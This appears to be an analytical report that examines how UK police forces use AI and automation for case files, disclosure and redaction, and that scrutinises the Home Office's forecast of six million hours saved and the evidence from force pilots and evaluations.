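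Checking for missing points could be a safer use of a language model than writing the summary, because an officer can dismiss a false alarm. In the pub case, the tool might flag that nobody has yet established whether the dentist can link the broken tooth to the punch. But a list of points to prove covers only what the prosecution needs. Unless the tool also checks for possible defences, it could help officers fill the gaps in their case without showing them the evidence against it.

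The project estimated that the tool could halve the time needed to prepare files if it were developed further. Derbyshire Constabulary has also tried the tool, but the developers still had to validate it in everyday police work, according to the Office of Police Chief Scientific Adviser. Neither account of the project gives an error rate.

Avon and Somerset Police has published an accuracy figure for a narrower task, classifying crimes. Its tool, built with IBM, reads reports of low-level crimes and assigns each to a category in the Home Office's rules for counting crime. It was right more than 96% of the time, according to Police STAR Fund's *A generative AI platform for policing*. The summary does not give the number of reports, explain who decided the correct answers, or compare the tool with the staff who normally do this work.

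A single accuracy figure can also hide failures in rare categories. If 40 of 1,000 reports describe a more serious offence than the rest, a tool that classified all 40 as minor and got everything else right would be 96% accurate. There is no sign that the Avon and Somerset tool fails in this way, but the force would need to publish recall for each category to rule it out.

The projects in Hertfordshire, West Mercia and Avon and Somerset used real police material, though only Avon and Somerset has published an accuracy figure. The more detailed tests of recall and omissions used company documents and medical notes. Police forces could run similar tests on their own closed cases, where they already know which evidence mattered.

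### Writing disclosure schedules

In most cases officers prepare two disclosure schedules. The ordinary one normally goes to the defence, and the other lists sensitive material that the defence does not see.

The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) sets out plans to pilot software that helps write these schedules. For the pub assault, a language model might read the phone download and describe one item as "messages between victim and suspect, including threats by both". That would be far more useful to a prosecutor than "phone download". If the model instead wrote "including threats by the suspect", the description would be true but would omit the victim's threats, so the prosecutor would have no reason to ask for the messages that support self-defence.

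The government also wants officers to make more use of metadata schedules, which list details that a computer already holds, such as the sender, date and file name. Ordinary software can produce these without a language model, so there is little risk of an invented description. But a prosecutor can learn very little from the name and date of a photograph. Officers can also describe a large group of similar items together, as long as they separately list anything that may help the defence. They or their software must first find that material, and anything they miss will not be listed separately.

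AI drafts can themselves add items to the schedule. In the Hertfordshire trial, officers had to disclose every version of each transcript and statement that ADA helped to produce. Calder and colleagues warn that the defence could use an invented detail in an early draft to question the witness, even if the officer had since removed it.

The Home Office intends to check that the software is accurate in working conditions before wider use, but its plan does not specify the test. Closed cases would again be a good source of material. Researchers could give the software the unused material from cases where the defence eventually received something important, then ask prosecutors who did not know the outcome whether the software's description of that item would have made them inspect it. Repeating the test with officers' descriptions would show whether the software was an improvement. It could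 be one even with a fairly high error rate, because so many schedules are inadequate now.

### Robotic process automation

Much of what forces call automation does not involve a language model. With robotic process automation, staff set out in advance every step the software will take, such as opening the crime record, copying a date of birth into another form and saving that form in the right folder.

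This software does not write its own account of events, so it will not invent a witness. But if the crime record has the wrong date of birth, it will copy the mistake into every form. It can also fail when a box is empty or when a supplier changes the layout of a screen. A well-designed system then stops and passes the case to a member of staff, so staff need time to deal with these cases.

Automated copying is fairly simple to test, because a force can compare each copied entry with the original. A near-perfect score would be realistic for this work, but it would not be evidence that a language model could summarise the same case accurately. Similarly, if a force reports thousands of hours saved through "automation", the saving may come entirely from copying and filing. Some products use fixed rules to collect the documents and a language model to write about them, so a single total for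 hours saved would not show how much of the saving came from the language model.

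## The official forecasts of hours saved

In the largest forecast of hours saved, the government expects AI to free six million police hours a year, equivalent to 3,000 full-time officers. The Home Office explains its method in a footnote to the white paper and asks readers to treat the figure as "a rough approximation of magnitude".

### How the Home Office reached six million

Officials worked out the average number of hours saved per pound across a range of AI pilots and tools already in use, mostly for redacting and triaging files. They then multiplied this average by the planned spending. They did not start from the hours officers spend on each task and estimate how many of those hours AI could remove.

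The footnote gives neither the average nor the exact spending figure. If officials used the £115m figure for AI and automation, spread evenly over three years, annual spending would be £38.3m, and each pound would have to save about 9.4 minutes a year.

Official figures for audio-visual redaction are close to that. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reports in *Police productivity* (2025) that the Home Office set aside £4.5m in 2025-26 to help up to 27 forces with this redaction. Their proportional share of the Home Office's forecast national saving would be about 620,000 hours a year, or 8.3 minutes per pound. At that rate, £38.3m would save 5.3 million hours.

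Officials may have calculated the rate differently, but redaction alone can produce one of about the right size. The rate is uncertain, though, because the redaction saving is itself a forecast and the £4.5m excludes forces' own spending. If forces matched the grant pound for pound, the 5.3 million hours would fall to about 2.6 million.

The rate also fits some of the spending much better than the rest. Some of the money is for live facial recognition, and there is no reason to expect a pound spent on a camera van to save as much desk time as a pound spent on redaction. By July, the Home Office was attributing the six million hours to PoliceAI's £75m, which is about a third less money, so each pound would have to save about 50% more time.

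### Converting hours into officers

Official figures convert hours into officers at three different rates. Dividing six million hours by 3,000 officers gives 2,000 hours each. For its redaction forecast, the Home Office assumed that an officer works 20 shifts of 7.5 hours a month, or 1,800 hours a year. In 2024, under the previous government, the Home Office's *Policing Productivity Review Government Response* equated 38 million hours with 20,000 officers, or 1,900 hours each.

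| Hours per officer per year | Officers equivalent to 6 million hours | Officers equivalent to the redaction forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 3,333 | 550 |
| 1,900 | 3,158 | 521 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 495 |

The rate of 2,000 hours per officer slightly understates how many officers the saving equals. An officer would have to work 267 shifts of 7.5 hours to reach 2,000 hours, which is more than the number of weekdays in a year. At 1,800 hours, the same saving would equal 3,333 officers instead of 3,000. If the 3,000 officers were the reliable figure instead, the saving would be only 5.4 million hours. Either way, the difference is about a tenth, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the hours themselves.

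The redaction forecast is 11,000 officer days saved a month, or 990,000 hours a year. That could supply about a sixth of the six million hours, but it may not count towards that total, because the white paper lists redaction and robotic process automation as additional to PoliceAI.

At least five million hours must then come from other tasks, and case files alone could not provide them. At the Policing Productivity Review's figure of 14 hours a file, all the files that police send for a charging decision take about 2.5 million hours a year. Software that did all of that work would still leave the Home Office 3.5 million hours short. Complex cases take longer than 14 hours, and officers also spend time on disclosure after charge, searching CCTV and recording crimes that never reach a prosecutor, but the savings on those tasks would have to be very large to make up the shortfall.

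### The 60% saving on redaction

The forecast of 990,000 hours is based on an estimate that better tools could save up to 60% of the time officers spend redacting audio and video. The Accelerated Capability Environment worked with 16 forces, interviewing teams and timing their redaction of files. The researchers got the 60% figure by comparing current practice in several forces with redaction of the same footage using better tools and a redesigned process.

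Using the same footage was sensible, because an easier clip on one side would have distorted the comparison. But the researchers changed the software and the process together, so nobody can tell how much of the saving came from each. A force might save much less than 60% if it buys the software but keeps its old process, or save a good deal just by adopting clearer rules about what to mask. To separate the two effects, the researchers would also have needed to time the new software with the old process and the old software with the new one.

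The national forecast may also be too high because it appears to apply a full 60% saving everywhere, whereas the case study has 60% in its title but "up to 60%" in its findings. However, the forecast leaves out footage that officers redact for cases they never send to the CPS, which lowers its estimate of the hours saved.

The estimate of current hours is at least as doubtful as the percentage. If 990,000 hours are 60% of the total, officers now spend 1.65 million hours a year on audio-visual redaction, or 9.2 hours for each of roughly 180,000 files. That would make sense if every file contained about an hour of footage and each hour of footage took nine hours to redact, the average the case study reports. But the Policing Productivity Review allowed only 14 hours for building a whole file, including all redaction.

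Applying Thames Valley's rule of thumb to the recordings in the NPCC's sample of files gives a national total of only about 220,000 hours. Saving 60% of that would free 132,000 hours a year, equivalent to about 73 officers instead of 550. The real figure could well be between the two, because footage has probably grown since 2023 and some of it needs no masking. The estimate of 550 officers will remain uncertain until forces time a proper sample of ordinary files.

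### Ten officers for the cost of one

The Home Office says robotic process automation can do the work of ten officers for the cost of one, partly because it runs day and night. It cites benefits data for this claim, but the white paper does not include the data.

The software could plausibly do the work of ten officers. A program running all year works 8,760 hours, nearly five times an officer's 1,800, so it would have to work only about twice as fast as a person. Software should easily manage that for a task like copying a date of birth between forms.

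The program saves time only if it has enough work to do. To replace ten officers, it needs tasks that would otherwise take people 18,000 hours a year. If a force has only 3,600 hours of suitable copying and filing, the program saves the work of two people, no matter how many nights it is available.

The "cost of one" depends on what the Home Office counted. Besides the licence, there is the cost of staff to set up and maintain each process and handle the exceptions. Some of the work belongs to civilian staff, who are cheaper than officers, so comparing the software only with officers makes the software look like better value than it is.

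The Home Office also says that the programme already saves the taxpayer more than it costs, which is easier to believe. It values the hours in its redaction forecast at about £1.7m a month, or £20.60 an hour. At that rate, the programme would need to save about 490,000 hours to recover the £10.1m spent on automation in 27 forces, or about 18,000 hours per force over its life. That seems achievable over a few years, though covering forces' own costs would require more hours.

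### The time left after checking

A useful forecast has to count the work that a tool creates as well as the work it removes:

net time saved = manual time − (machine handling + checking + correction)

Machine handling includes uploading the material, choosing settings and exporting the result. The table applies the formula to an hour of body camera footage and to a summary of the four witness statements in the pub assault. The nine-hour figure comes from the Accelerated Capability Environment, and the other times are invented for illustration.

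| | Redacting an hour of footage | Summarising four statements |
|---|---|---|
| Manual time | 9 hours | 60 minutes |
| Machine handling | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Checking | 2 hours | 40 minutes |
| Correction | 1 hour 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Net time saved | 5 hours 24 minutes (60%) | 7 minutes (12%) |

With the footage, the officer watches the whole recording at half speed, fixes the faces that the software missed and still saves 60%, because drawing masks by hand is much slower than checking them. But if a crowded scene makes her watch at quarter speed, checking takes four hours and the saving drops to 38%.

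The summary is different because the officer spent most of the original hour reading. The software can write a page in seconds, but the officer still has to reread the statements to catch omissions. An officer who took all four statements herself might check the draft faster, but she could also have written the summary faster.

A saving of seven minutes is so small that correcting mistakes later could use it up. If prosecutors sent back one summary in ten because of an error, and each took an hour to correct, corrections would take an average of six minutes per summary, leaving the officer a net saving of one minute.

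A pilot that timed only the drafting would show a saving of 57 minutes for the same summary. Across 180,000 files a year, that would be 171,000 hours, compared with 21,000 after checking and correction. Since the Home Office built its average from existing pilots, the forecast of six million hours depends heavily on whether those pilots measured net time, which isn't stated in the footnote.

### Whether pilot savings would hold nationally

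Early pilots tend to start where software can help most, such as redaction, which is slow and repetitive. A force that volunteers to test a tool also probably has an enthusiastic team and an attentive supplier. Later spending has to cover harder tasks, less willing forces and older computer systems, so each pound may save less time on average. Forces are also more likely to publicise a pilot that went well, which would raise any average based on published results.

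Savings from different tools can overlap too. Suppose a triage tool lets an officer discard half the footage in a case, and a redaction tool saves 60% of the time on whatever she has to redact. Together they save 80% of the redaction time, rather than the 110% you would get by adding the two savings, because the second tool only works on the half that remains.

An earlier forecast for police science shows how fast a total can grow when savings are scaled up to every force. Police Professional's *Better investment in science and technology would free-up 15 million hours* reported an official estimate that a group of projects had saved 347,656 hours a year. If all 43 forces made similar gains, the total could reach 15 million. That is almost exactly 43 times 347,656, as if the whole saving had come from one force. If the projects had been spread over five forces, the same method would have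 given three million.

Returns could also improve with scale. PoliceAI can test a model once for everybody and buy licences in bulk, and suppliers may improve their products. But the record of national police programmes is discouraging. The Police Transformation Programme cost £373m between 2015-16 and 2019-20. The National Audit Office found that it had produced £112m of benefits by the end of that period, against a target of £413m. If AI also achieved 27% of its target, it would free 1.6 million hours a year.

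That would still be a lot of time, which is part of the case for using a rough forecast. The Treasury has to compare AI with other ways of spending the money, and having no estimate of the benefit would not make that choice more rigorous. If an hour is valued at £20.60, spending £38.3m a year breaks even at about 1.9 million hours saved. The forecast could be three times too high and the plan would still roughly break even on paper, before counting what forces spend. If the hours saved were 27% of the target, the plan would fall slightly short of breaking even.

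A rough figure is good enough for that sort of test, but much less suitable for planning rotas or promising the public extra officers, because both depend on which forces save the hours and when.

### From the first year to 2028

In January the Home Office presented the forecast of six million hours saved alongside the tasks planned for PoliceAI's first year, and gave no later date for reaching that figure. Think Digital Partners' *Government's £140 million investment signals new era of AI-enabled policing* (2026) reported the promise as "up to" six million hours a year returned to frontline policing.

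At PoliceAI's launch in June, Jones promised to save "at least" six million hours by the end of 2028, without saying "per year". Taken literally, this is a total over about two and a half years, or 2.4 million hours a year. She probably meant six million a year, since she still equated the figure with 3,000 full-time officers. On the same day, Police Professional's *Government says PoliceAI could save 6 million officer hours a year* (2026) reported the figure as annual, and the Home Office's July announcement also gave it as a yearly saving by 2028.

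The later date is more realistic because the pilots are due to run until March 2027 and the national rollout follows them. But the forecast stayed at six million hours even though the date, the wording and the budget credited with the savings all changed. The Home Office has not said whether it redid the calculation.

The Policing Productivity Review's largest forecast has also been reported inconsistently. Alan Pughsley, who led the review, put the potential saving at 38 million hours "over the coming five years", according to Police Professional's *Seizing productivity gains will improve trust and confidence in policing, review finds*. The previous government gave the figure as 38 million hours every year, which is five times as much, while the National Audit Office used the five-year period. Pughsley compared the saving to another recruitment drive like the one that added 20,000 officers,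 which fits the annual figure better. The National Audit Office also found that the Home Office had not tracked overall progress and that the potential benefits had not yet appeared.

### Where the freed hours go

Chief constables decide how officers use the time saved on redaction, so it will not necessarily go to patrols. The Home Office gives chief constables' independence as one reason why the benefits are hard to forecast. An investigator who saves five hours on a file will probably start on the next one, which could help victims a great deal without adding officers to patrols.

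Most of the savings will also come in small amounts. Saving seven minutes on each of 15,000 summaries adds up to one officer's working year, but a force can use that time to move an officer to a neighbourhood team only if it reorganises work so that fewer people prepare files. Faster redaction may also create new work if prosecutors respond by asking for more footage.

Andy Marsh, discussing a different scheme with the Public Accounts Committee in November 2025, described £19m of saved police time as "not a cashable saving". The force still pays the same salaries and gets more working time in return. It can turn that time into cash only by employing fewer people or paying for less overtime, and then the hours are no longer available for extra policing.

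Forces will feel some pressure to use the time saved to cut spending. The NPCC expects their combined deficit to grow from £0.4bn in 2025-26 to £0.6bn in 2028-29, though that estimate leaves out possible efficiency savings. Until April 2026, a force that cut officer numbers risked losing a grant. The government then abolished the grant and its headcount targets, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*, a set of replies to the Public Accounts Committee. Forces can now replace officers in desk jobs with cheaper civilian staff, but they can also more easily use time savings to shrink the workforce.

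However, the same reforms reserve £363m in 2026-27 for neighbourhood policing. A force can earn some of this money by moving officers out of support roles, so it has a reason to use spare hours to fill visible posts. Redeployed officers already count towards the government's target of 13,000 more people in neighbourhood teams, so ministers would be counting them twice if they also included them in the 3,000 officers freed by AI.

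To find out whether the time saved reaches the front line, the Home Office would need to measure what officers do before and after they get the tools. It could start from its police activity survey of February 2023, in which officers and staff in 35 of the 43 forces recorded how they spent their time. The National Audit Office has recommended repeating the survey. In April 2026 the government was still developing a measure of productivity for individual forces.

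A new survey should separate time spent on redaction, file building and checking AI output from time spent on patrol and investigation, with separate figures for officers and civilian staff. The Home Office could run it in the pilot forces and in similar forces still waiting for the tools, then repeat it a year later. If paperwork time fell in the pilot forces, and patrol or investigation time rose more there than in the other forces, the saved time would have gone to the work ministers promised. If redaction time fell but total desk time did not, the saved time would have gone to other paperwork.

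The survey would also need figures for completed investigations, time to charge and files returned by the CPS, because a force could cut its hours by doing its paperwork badly. The Home Office would have to collect the first round soon. The government wants all 43 forces to have the tools in 2027, and once they do, there will be no forces without them for comparison.

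## What police forces report from their own pilots

The national forecasts depend on pilots in individual forces. Nearly all public information about those pilots comes from the forces, the national programmes behind them or the companies that sell the software. Some of the reported savings are very large, but their significance depends on what officers would have done without the software and whether anyone counted the time spent checking its output.

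### Redaction in Bedfordshire, Devon, Cornwall and Dorset

Bedfordshire Police ran one of the better-designed tests in May 2023. It had three products, including the one its officers already used, each redact more than 200 documents, and it marked the results against strict criteria. Riven's DocDefender processed the most pages per user, and the force began using it the following month. According to the College of Policing's entry, the force expects to save 9,525.60 hours a year once the product is fully embedded, equivalent to the working time of about five officers.

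The entry does not explain the calculation, and the figure is surprisingly large. The Policing Productivity Review estimated that redacting text before charge takes 770,000 hours across England and Wales. Bedfordshire has a little over 1% of the population, so its share would be about 9,000 hours. For the figure to be right, the tool would have to save more time than the force seems to spend on this work. The difference may arise because officers also redact documents after charge and for other purposes, or because the force allowed more than two minutes a page.

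Some accounts put the time saved in Bedfordshire at 80%. The College's entry has no percentage for time (its 92% is for accuracy), but it includes officers' stories. One detective redacted a 578-page phone download in 20 minutes, a job that would once have taken "a couple of days". That is about two seconds a page, so she cannot have read the download for details the software had missed. If she had spent another 30 seconds checking each page, the job would have taken just over five hours. Compared with two eight-hour days, that would still save 68% of the time, rather than the 98% implied by the 20-minute figure.

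Devon and Cornwall Police and Dorset Police, which run some departments jointly, have been more cautious. About 100 of their officers and staff are trying Secure Redact, an AI tool that masks chosen kinds of personal detail. Devon & Cornwall Police's *Freedom of Information (FOI) Act request* (2026), a reply dated 31 July, gives no estimate of hours saved across the two forces because the early results covered only a few areas of work. It notes that the national redaction programme expects savings of 30–60%. The Home Office's forecast of 990,000 hours saved assumes 60%, and at 30% it would be about 495,000.

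The two forces planned to review the evidence in July and September 2026 and then decide whether to give more officers the software. As of early December, they do not appear to have published a decision. Funding could be one obstacle, because in May the board that oversees their joint projects did not know whether Dorset had set aside money for redaction, according to Devon & Cornwall Police's *Joint Strategic Change Board Meeting held on Thursday 7 May 2026* (2026).

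Avon and Somerset Police, which neighbours the Devon and Cornwall and Dorset forces, stopped using Secure Redact on 31 March 2026, according to *Use of AI Technologies*, another freedom of information reply. The reply does not give a reason, so the problem could have been price, accuracy or something else.

### Transcription and translation

The Tackling Organised Exploitation Programme (TOEX) supplies forces with tools for complex investigations. In his February letter, Lord Katz credited one of its transcription tools with saving an estimated 33,000 investigator hours, but he did not give the period, the number of users or the method. TOEX's *Capabilities Environment launch* shows that the programme was still testing its transcription application around the start of 2024. The hours were therefore probably saved over about two years, which would equal the work of nine full-time officers.

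The obvious way to produce such an estimate is to multiply the length of the recordings by the time it takes to type up each hour. If typing takes four hours per hour of sound, a saving of 33,000 hours would correspond to 8,250 hours of recordings. But the saving from the same software also depends on how investigators work. If they listened to each recording once to check the transcript, the saving would fall to 24,750 hours. If, without the software, they would have typed up only half of the recordings and just listened to the rest, it would fall further, to about 12,400 hours.

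Katz also reported more than £42m in "opportunity savings" from the programme's tools. Investigators' time can account for very little of this, since 33,000 hours are worth about £680,000 at the Home Office's redaction rate of £20.60 an hour. Much of the rest may come from translation. The TOEX Programme describes a force that was quoted £2,000 and two weeks to have 6,000 lines of Iraqi text translated by hand. The programme's software translated them in under five minutes for 83p.

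By January 2024 the software had translated more than 290 million characters for £2,410. At that rate, 83p buys about 100,000 characters, so the translator's quote works out at 2p a character, or £5.8m for all 290 million. If the programme values its translations in this way, a few more years of use could easily produce a savings figure of tens of millions of pounds. But forces would not have paid for most of those translations, because investigators would have had only the messages that looked important translated.

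The translations are still useful, because an investigator who can skim a whole phone in English may find a message that nobody would have paid to translate. But including this benefit in a total of money saved makes it look like money that a force could spend on something else.

The TOEX Programme partly evaluates its own tools. The company Simpson Associates developed the translation application with the programme's in-house team, using Microsoft's translation service, according to The Emergency Tech Show, a trade event. An outside consultancy, Crest Advisory, found that the tools had shown "significant value and efficiency", but this is the programme's own account of Crest's work, in its *TOEX economic update*.

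### Searching the evidence in large cases

The Home Office presented the kidnapping case, in which police reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours, as a result from "early trials". It did not name the tool or say whether the three hours were the time the computer took to process the footage, the time officers spent looking at the results, or both.

Detectives would also be unlikely to watch all 800 hours. If the footage came from 40 cameras running for 20 hours each, and they knew roughly when the kidnapping happened, they might start with one hour from each camera. The software would then have saved one officer a week of viewing rather than 20 weeks, which would still be valuable when a victim is missing.

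Cumbria Police had a similar case, possibly the same one. Arroyo (2024), in *Boosting Investigation Efficiency for Cumbria Police*, wrote that officers searched 1,200 hours of video and identified a kidnapping suspect in under an hour. The article appeared on the blog of BriefCam, which makes the software. Identifying a suspect also takes less work than reviewing all the footage, because officers can stop when they find him. To meet their disclosure duties, they may have to search the footage again for anything that helps his defence, and BriefCam's figure would not include that time.

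These cases imply that software cuts viewing time by more than 99%. Biometric Update reported that the video search system two forces were testing in January was supposed to be 60% faster. A 60% cut would reduce 800 hours to 320, or eight working weeks. The figures most likely differ because the larger ones come from individual successes and the smaller one from more ordinary use.

The Home Office's other example was "half a million e-books of data translated instantly". If an e-book has 80,000 words, that is 40 billion words, and a translator who managed 2,500 a day would need 16 million working days. Translating it all by hand was therefore never a realistic alternative to the software.

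Avon and Somerset Police has the fullest public record of any force, from its trial of Söze, a search tool developed in Australia and supplied by Akkodis. Söze searches all the photos, video, sound and text in a case together, so investigators do not have to log in to one system after another. The force tried it on 27 complex cases. Martin (2024) reported in *AI could be used to solve Britain's most notorious cold cases* that Söze reviewed all the material in 30 hours, which would have taken a person up to 81 years.

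That is three years of reading for each case, which no force would pay for. The 30 hours are also doubtful. Irish Legal News' *England* reported just over six hours for what it called a "data structuring analysis". Structuring data means putting it into a form that people can search. If the computer was doing that, the reported time ended before the investigators began their own work.

Avon and Somerset PCC's *Final Business Case* (2024), a decision by the elected police and crime commissioner (PCC) who oversees the force, set out a longer trial of Söze. The trial was to run for 15 months, with more cases and more users, to measure the benefits before a decision in September 2025. It took 18 months. In February 2026 the commissioner, Clare Moody, approved a three-year contract, and the force planned to give Söze to about 800 officers.

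By then, no figure for time saved had been published. Avon and Somerset PCC's *SOZE* (2026) lists better discovery of evidence, improved wellbeing among officers and less reliance on specialists, but gives no numbers for any of them. The minutes of the meeting, Avon and Somerset PCC's *Governance and Scrutiny Board Agenda* (2026), record that the commissioner and her team had watched a demonstration and could see the tool's value, but still had questions about measurable benefits. Savings that the force could turn into cash were hard to identify, and only some of the trial users had demonstrated the expected efficiencies.

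Moody attached conditions, including reports every six months on how much officers use Söze. The minutes make clear that she also wanted the force to finish validating the AI before signing the contract. The decision notice words this condition as "the AI figure would be 100%", which could be misread as requiring perfect accuracy.

In its freedom of information reply, Avon and Somerset Police said it held no evaluations, audits or performance reviews of its AI systems, although the board had discussed a report on the Söze trial. The request dates from September 2025, so either the report did not exist yet or the force did not regard it as an evaluation.

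Even so, buying Söze may be a reasonable decision. The force paid £448,500 for a year's use during the trial. At £20.60 an hour, the tool would need to save about 21,800 hours a year to cover that price, or roughly half an hour a week for each of the 800 officers. A good search tool could plausibly save that much time in complex investigations, and the force could have checked by asking a few dozen detectives to keep time sheets.

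### Humberside's assistant and Greater Manchester's automation

Humberside Police tried an assistant called Cecil, which answers officers' questions about procedure from official policy, guidance and legislation. It does not prepare files, though an officer could ask it what a file needs. Coeus Software makes Cecil and sells the mobile platform it runs on. UKTN's *Yorkshire police force declares successful AI trial results* reported a possible saving of more than 23,000 hours a year if Cecil answered all of the force's procedural queries. BetaNews' *UK police trial AI system to support frontline officers with procedural advice* also described the figure as extrapolated. Neither article gave the number of officers involved.

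No tool is used every time it could be. Avon and Somerset PCC's *Governance and Scrutiny Board agenda* (2026) gives an actual usage rate for a different product, the Evidence-Based Investigative Tool, which takes investigators through set questions about a crime. They used it about ten times a day, on 8% of the crimes for which it was suitable. If Cecil answered 8% of Humberside's queries, it would save about 1,840 hours, the equivalent of one officer. Cecil is quicker to use and might be used much more often, but the projection depends almost entirely on the usage rate, which the trial could not have measured.

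Some of the time counted as saved may also never have been spent. An officer who is unsure of a rule might spend ten minutes looking it up, ask a colleague, or guess. Cecil often replies within seconds. For an officer who would have guessed, using it adds a few seconds. It may prevent a mistake, which is a good reason to have it, but it doesn't save that officer time.

Greater Manchester Police's figures are much closer to ordinary work. With the automation company Robiquity, the force built a process to handle crime reports that the public submit on a form. *GMP using AI and automation to free-up time for officers* (Jacques, 2025) reports that the process dealt with more than 9,000 forms in three months and saved ten minutes on each, or more than 200 days' work. The arithmetic is right, since ten minutes on each of 9,000 forms is 1,500 hours, or 200 days of 7.5 hours. At that rate, the time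 saved over a year would equal the work of a little more than three officers.

Staff previously processed these forms by hand, so the comparison is fair. The weak point is the ten-minute figure, which the force appears to have applied to every form. If the software could not handle 5% of the forms, and each of those took staff 20 minutes to sort out, the saving would fall by a tenth. The force could check this in a day by timing 50 forms.

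A second process carries out probation checks in domestic violence cases. It completed more than 7,200 checks and saved 33 days of officer time, or about two minutes a check. These savings are small and believable, but they come from robotic process automation or something close to it, not from language models.

### Case file summaries, Palantir and the national pilots

The pilots closest to the government's main promise have produced the least evidence. The UK government's factsheet cites a trial of AI that summarises case files, which appears to be the prototype that South Yorkshire Police built with Microsoft, Sheffield Hallam University and the software company Fuzzy Labs. The Office of Police Chief Scientific Adviser reports that the tool reduced the time spent preparing cases, but places it at level 4 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which normally means that it works in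 the laboratory. The project's own researchers forecast that it could halve preparation time.

The same office reports that Avon and Somerset worked with IBM to transcribe and categorise 44,700 calls using software. Doing this by hand would have taken more than 13,000 hours, or about 17 minutes a call. But the office says this information had previously gone unrecorded, so staff had not been spending those hours on it.

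Police are also developing tools with Palantir, an American data analysis company, that will let investigators use AI on data from mobile phones, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026). The tools could matter a great deal for disclosure, because phones hold much of the unused material. There are no savings to assess, because the tools were still in development in July.

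PoliceAI's pilots for 2026-27 should eventually be the most relevant. In July the Home Office added that PoliceAI would pilot automatic summaries of digital material, so that officers don't have to write a description of every file that might be relevant. No results seem to have been published by early December, so there are still no figures from everyday police work on summarising and disclosure, the two tasks where the government's plans are most ambitious.

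### Whether the work takes hours instead of weeks

In several of these examples, something took hours or minutes instead of weeks, but that doesn't show that the software saved anyone weeks of work.

| Example | Time with the software | Stated alternative | Would anyone have done it by hand? | Does the time include checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redacting a 578-page phone download | 20 minutes | A couple of days | Yes | Very little, at two seconds a page |
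| Translating 6,000 lines of text | Under 5 minutes | Two weeks | Probably, as a force had a quote | No sign of it |
| Reviewing 800 hours of footage | 3 hours | None given | Probably only part of it | Unclear |
| Running Söze on 27 cases | 30 hours, or 6 | Up to 81 years | No | No sign of it |
| Categorising 44,700 calls | Not given | More than 13,000 hours | No | No sign of it |
| Processing 9,000 crime reports | Not given | 10 minutes each | Yes | No sign of it |

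The translation comes closest to the promise, although the force would have waited two weeks for it and the translator might have spent only part of that time on the text. A shorter wait still helps an investigation, because detectives can act on a rough translation the same afternoon. If the text became important evidence, they would still need a human translator, and the force would have to pay some of the £2,000 after all.

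The savings are mostly minutes or days for work that people actually did by hand. The savings of months and years are for work that nobody would have done, because there was too much material to search without software. Being able to search it is useful, but it can increase an officer's workload, since she has to review, follow up and perhaps disclose each new message or face that the software finds.

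Officers already build an ordinary file in about 14 hours of work, so "hours instead of weeks" cannot describe working time for such a file. The weeks are mostly spent waiting, and none of the forces has reported whether its software shortens the wait by helping officers submit a complete file the first time.

### Uptake, local problems and the missing comparison group

Reports like these are useful for showing that a tool can run on police systems and that officers want it, and for finding problems that a national forecast would miss. Investigators in Avon and Somerset made little use of the Evidence-Based Investigative Tool, partly because it is a separate app. Forces that built it into the main mobile system reported better results. In March 2026, Devon, Cornwall and Dorset had 35 automations on their list, and with only their own staff they would not finish them until 2030. In the same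 round of budgeting, their board found that it had double-counted one saving from AI in human resources, and cut the total by about £40,000.

It is much harder for a force to show that a tool caused an improvement. With the Evidence-Based Investigative Tool, the average time to solve a crime fell from 12 days to nine. The tool may well have caused this, but the team that used it most investigates from desks, and investigators may have chosen it for simpler crimes, which would have been quicker to solve anyway. The force might also have had fewer crimes or more staff in those months.

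Investigators used the tool on only 8% of suitable crimes, so the force could compare those crimes with the many similar ones where they did not use it. This would be better than comparing crimes from before and after the tool was introduced, but it would not remove the effect of investigators choosing when to use it. To remove that effect, the force would have to assign the tool at random, for example by drawing lots to decide which teams get it first.

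Söze was a good opportunity to do this because the force could not train 800 officers at once. It planned to start with the officers who act as gatekeepers for the tool and to train others from September 2026. If it had instead chosen at random which investigation teams to train first, it could have compared the hours, charging times and returned files of teams with Söze against those of teams still waiting, at little extra cost.

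## Controlled trials and independent evaluations

No public controlled trial appears to have compared officers in England and Wales who have an AI tool for case files with similar officers who do not. The most informative experiments so far come from the United States, where police use AI to draft incident reports.

### The College of Policing's evaluations

The College set up four evaluations of AI tools with the consultancy Crest Advisory, all due to finish between March and June 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have published results from any of them.

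| Tool | Due | Design | Could it show that the tool caused a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant in Greater Manchester and British Transport Police | March 2026 | Accuracy tests, costs, and effects on selected uses | Depends on methods that the College had yet to choose |
| Digital investigation tools | April 2026 | Review of existing documents and of how forces introduced the tools | No |
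| Object recognition software | April 2026 | Focus on productivity | Unclear |
| AI agent for checking stop-and-search records | June 2026 | Areas with and without the agent, before and after | Yes, though not as firmly as a randomised trial |

The assistant, CoPA, answers officers' questions from documents by the College of Policing, the CPS and the government. The College planned to test CoPA's accuracy against other AI tools and weigh its costs against any benefits. Greater Manchester Police has also made Copilot Chat available across the force, so officers without CoPA can ask Copilot the same questions. A trial there might therefore measure CoPA's gain over another AI tool rather than over looking things up by hand.

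The College of Policing's *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools* covers software that processes, links and organises case data. Most of the forces' internal assessments suggested productivity gains, but the College wanted "more robust impact evaluation" before wider adoption. The project was meant to design that evaluation, so its report, if published, would not show whether the tools save time. The College's *Evaluation of object recognition software in policing* ran over the same months.

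The stop-and-search project is the closest to a proper trial. Sergeants must check the written grounds for searches, and in 2021 the police inspectorate found insufficient grounds in 14% of 9,378 records and weak grounds in another 22%. British Transport Police built an AI agent that compares an officer's grounds with the rules and drafts feedback for the sergeant to pass on. Six forces piloted it between October 2025 and January 2026, giving it to sergeants in only some areas, according to the College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI enhanced supervision of stop and search*.

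The evaluators compare the change in areas with the agent to the change in areas without it. Suppose the share of records with weak or insufficient grounds fell from 36% to 26% where sergeants had the agent, and from 36% to 31% where they did not. The estimated effect would be a fall of five percentage points, because the other five points would probably have happened without the agent.

The College calls this a quasi-experiment, meaning that the areas that got the agent were not chosen at random and may have differed from the others in other ways. Sergeants also report their own time savings in a survey. Officers might learn to write better grounds for the same searches, so the College also measures how many searches lead to a criminal justice outcome, which better wording alone would not raise.

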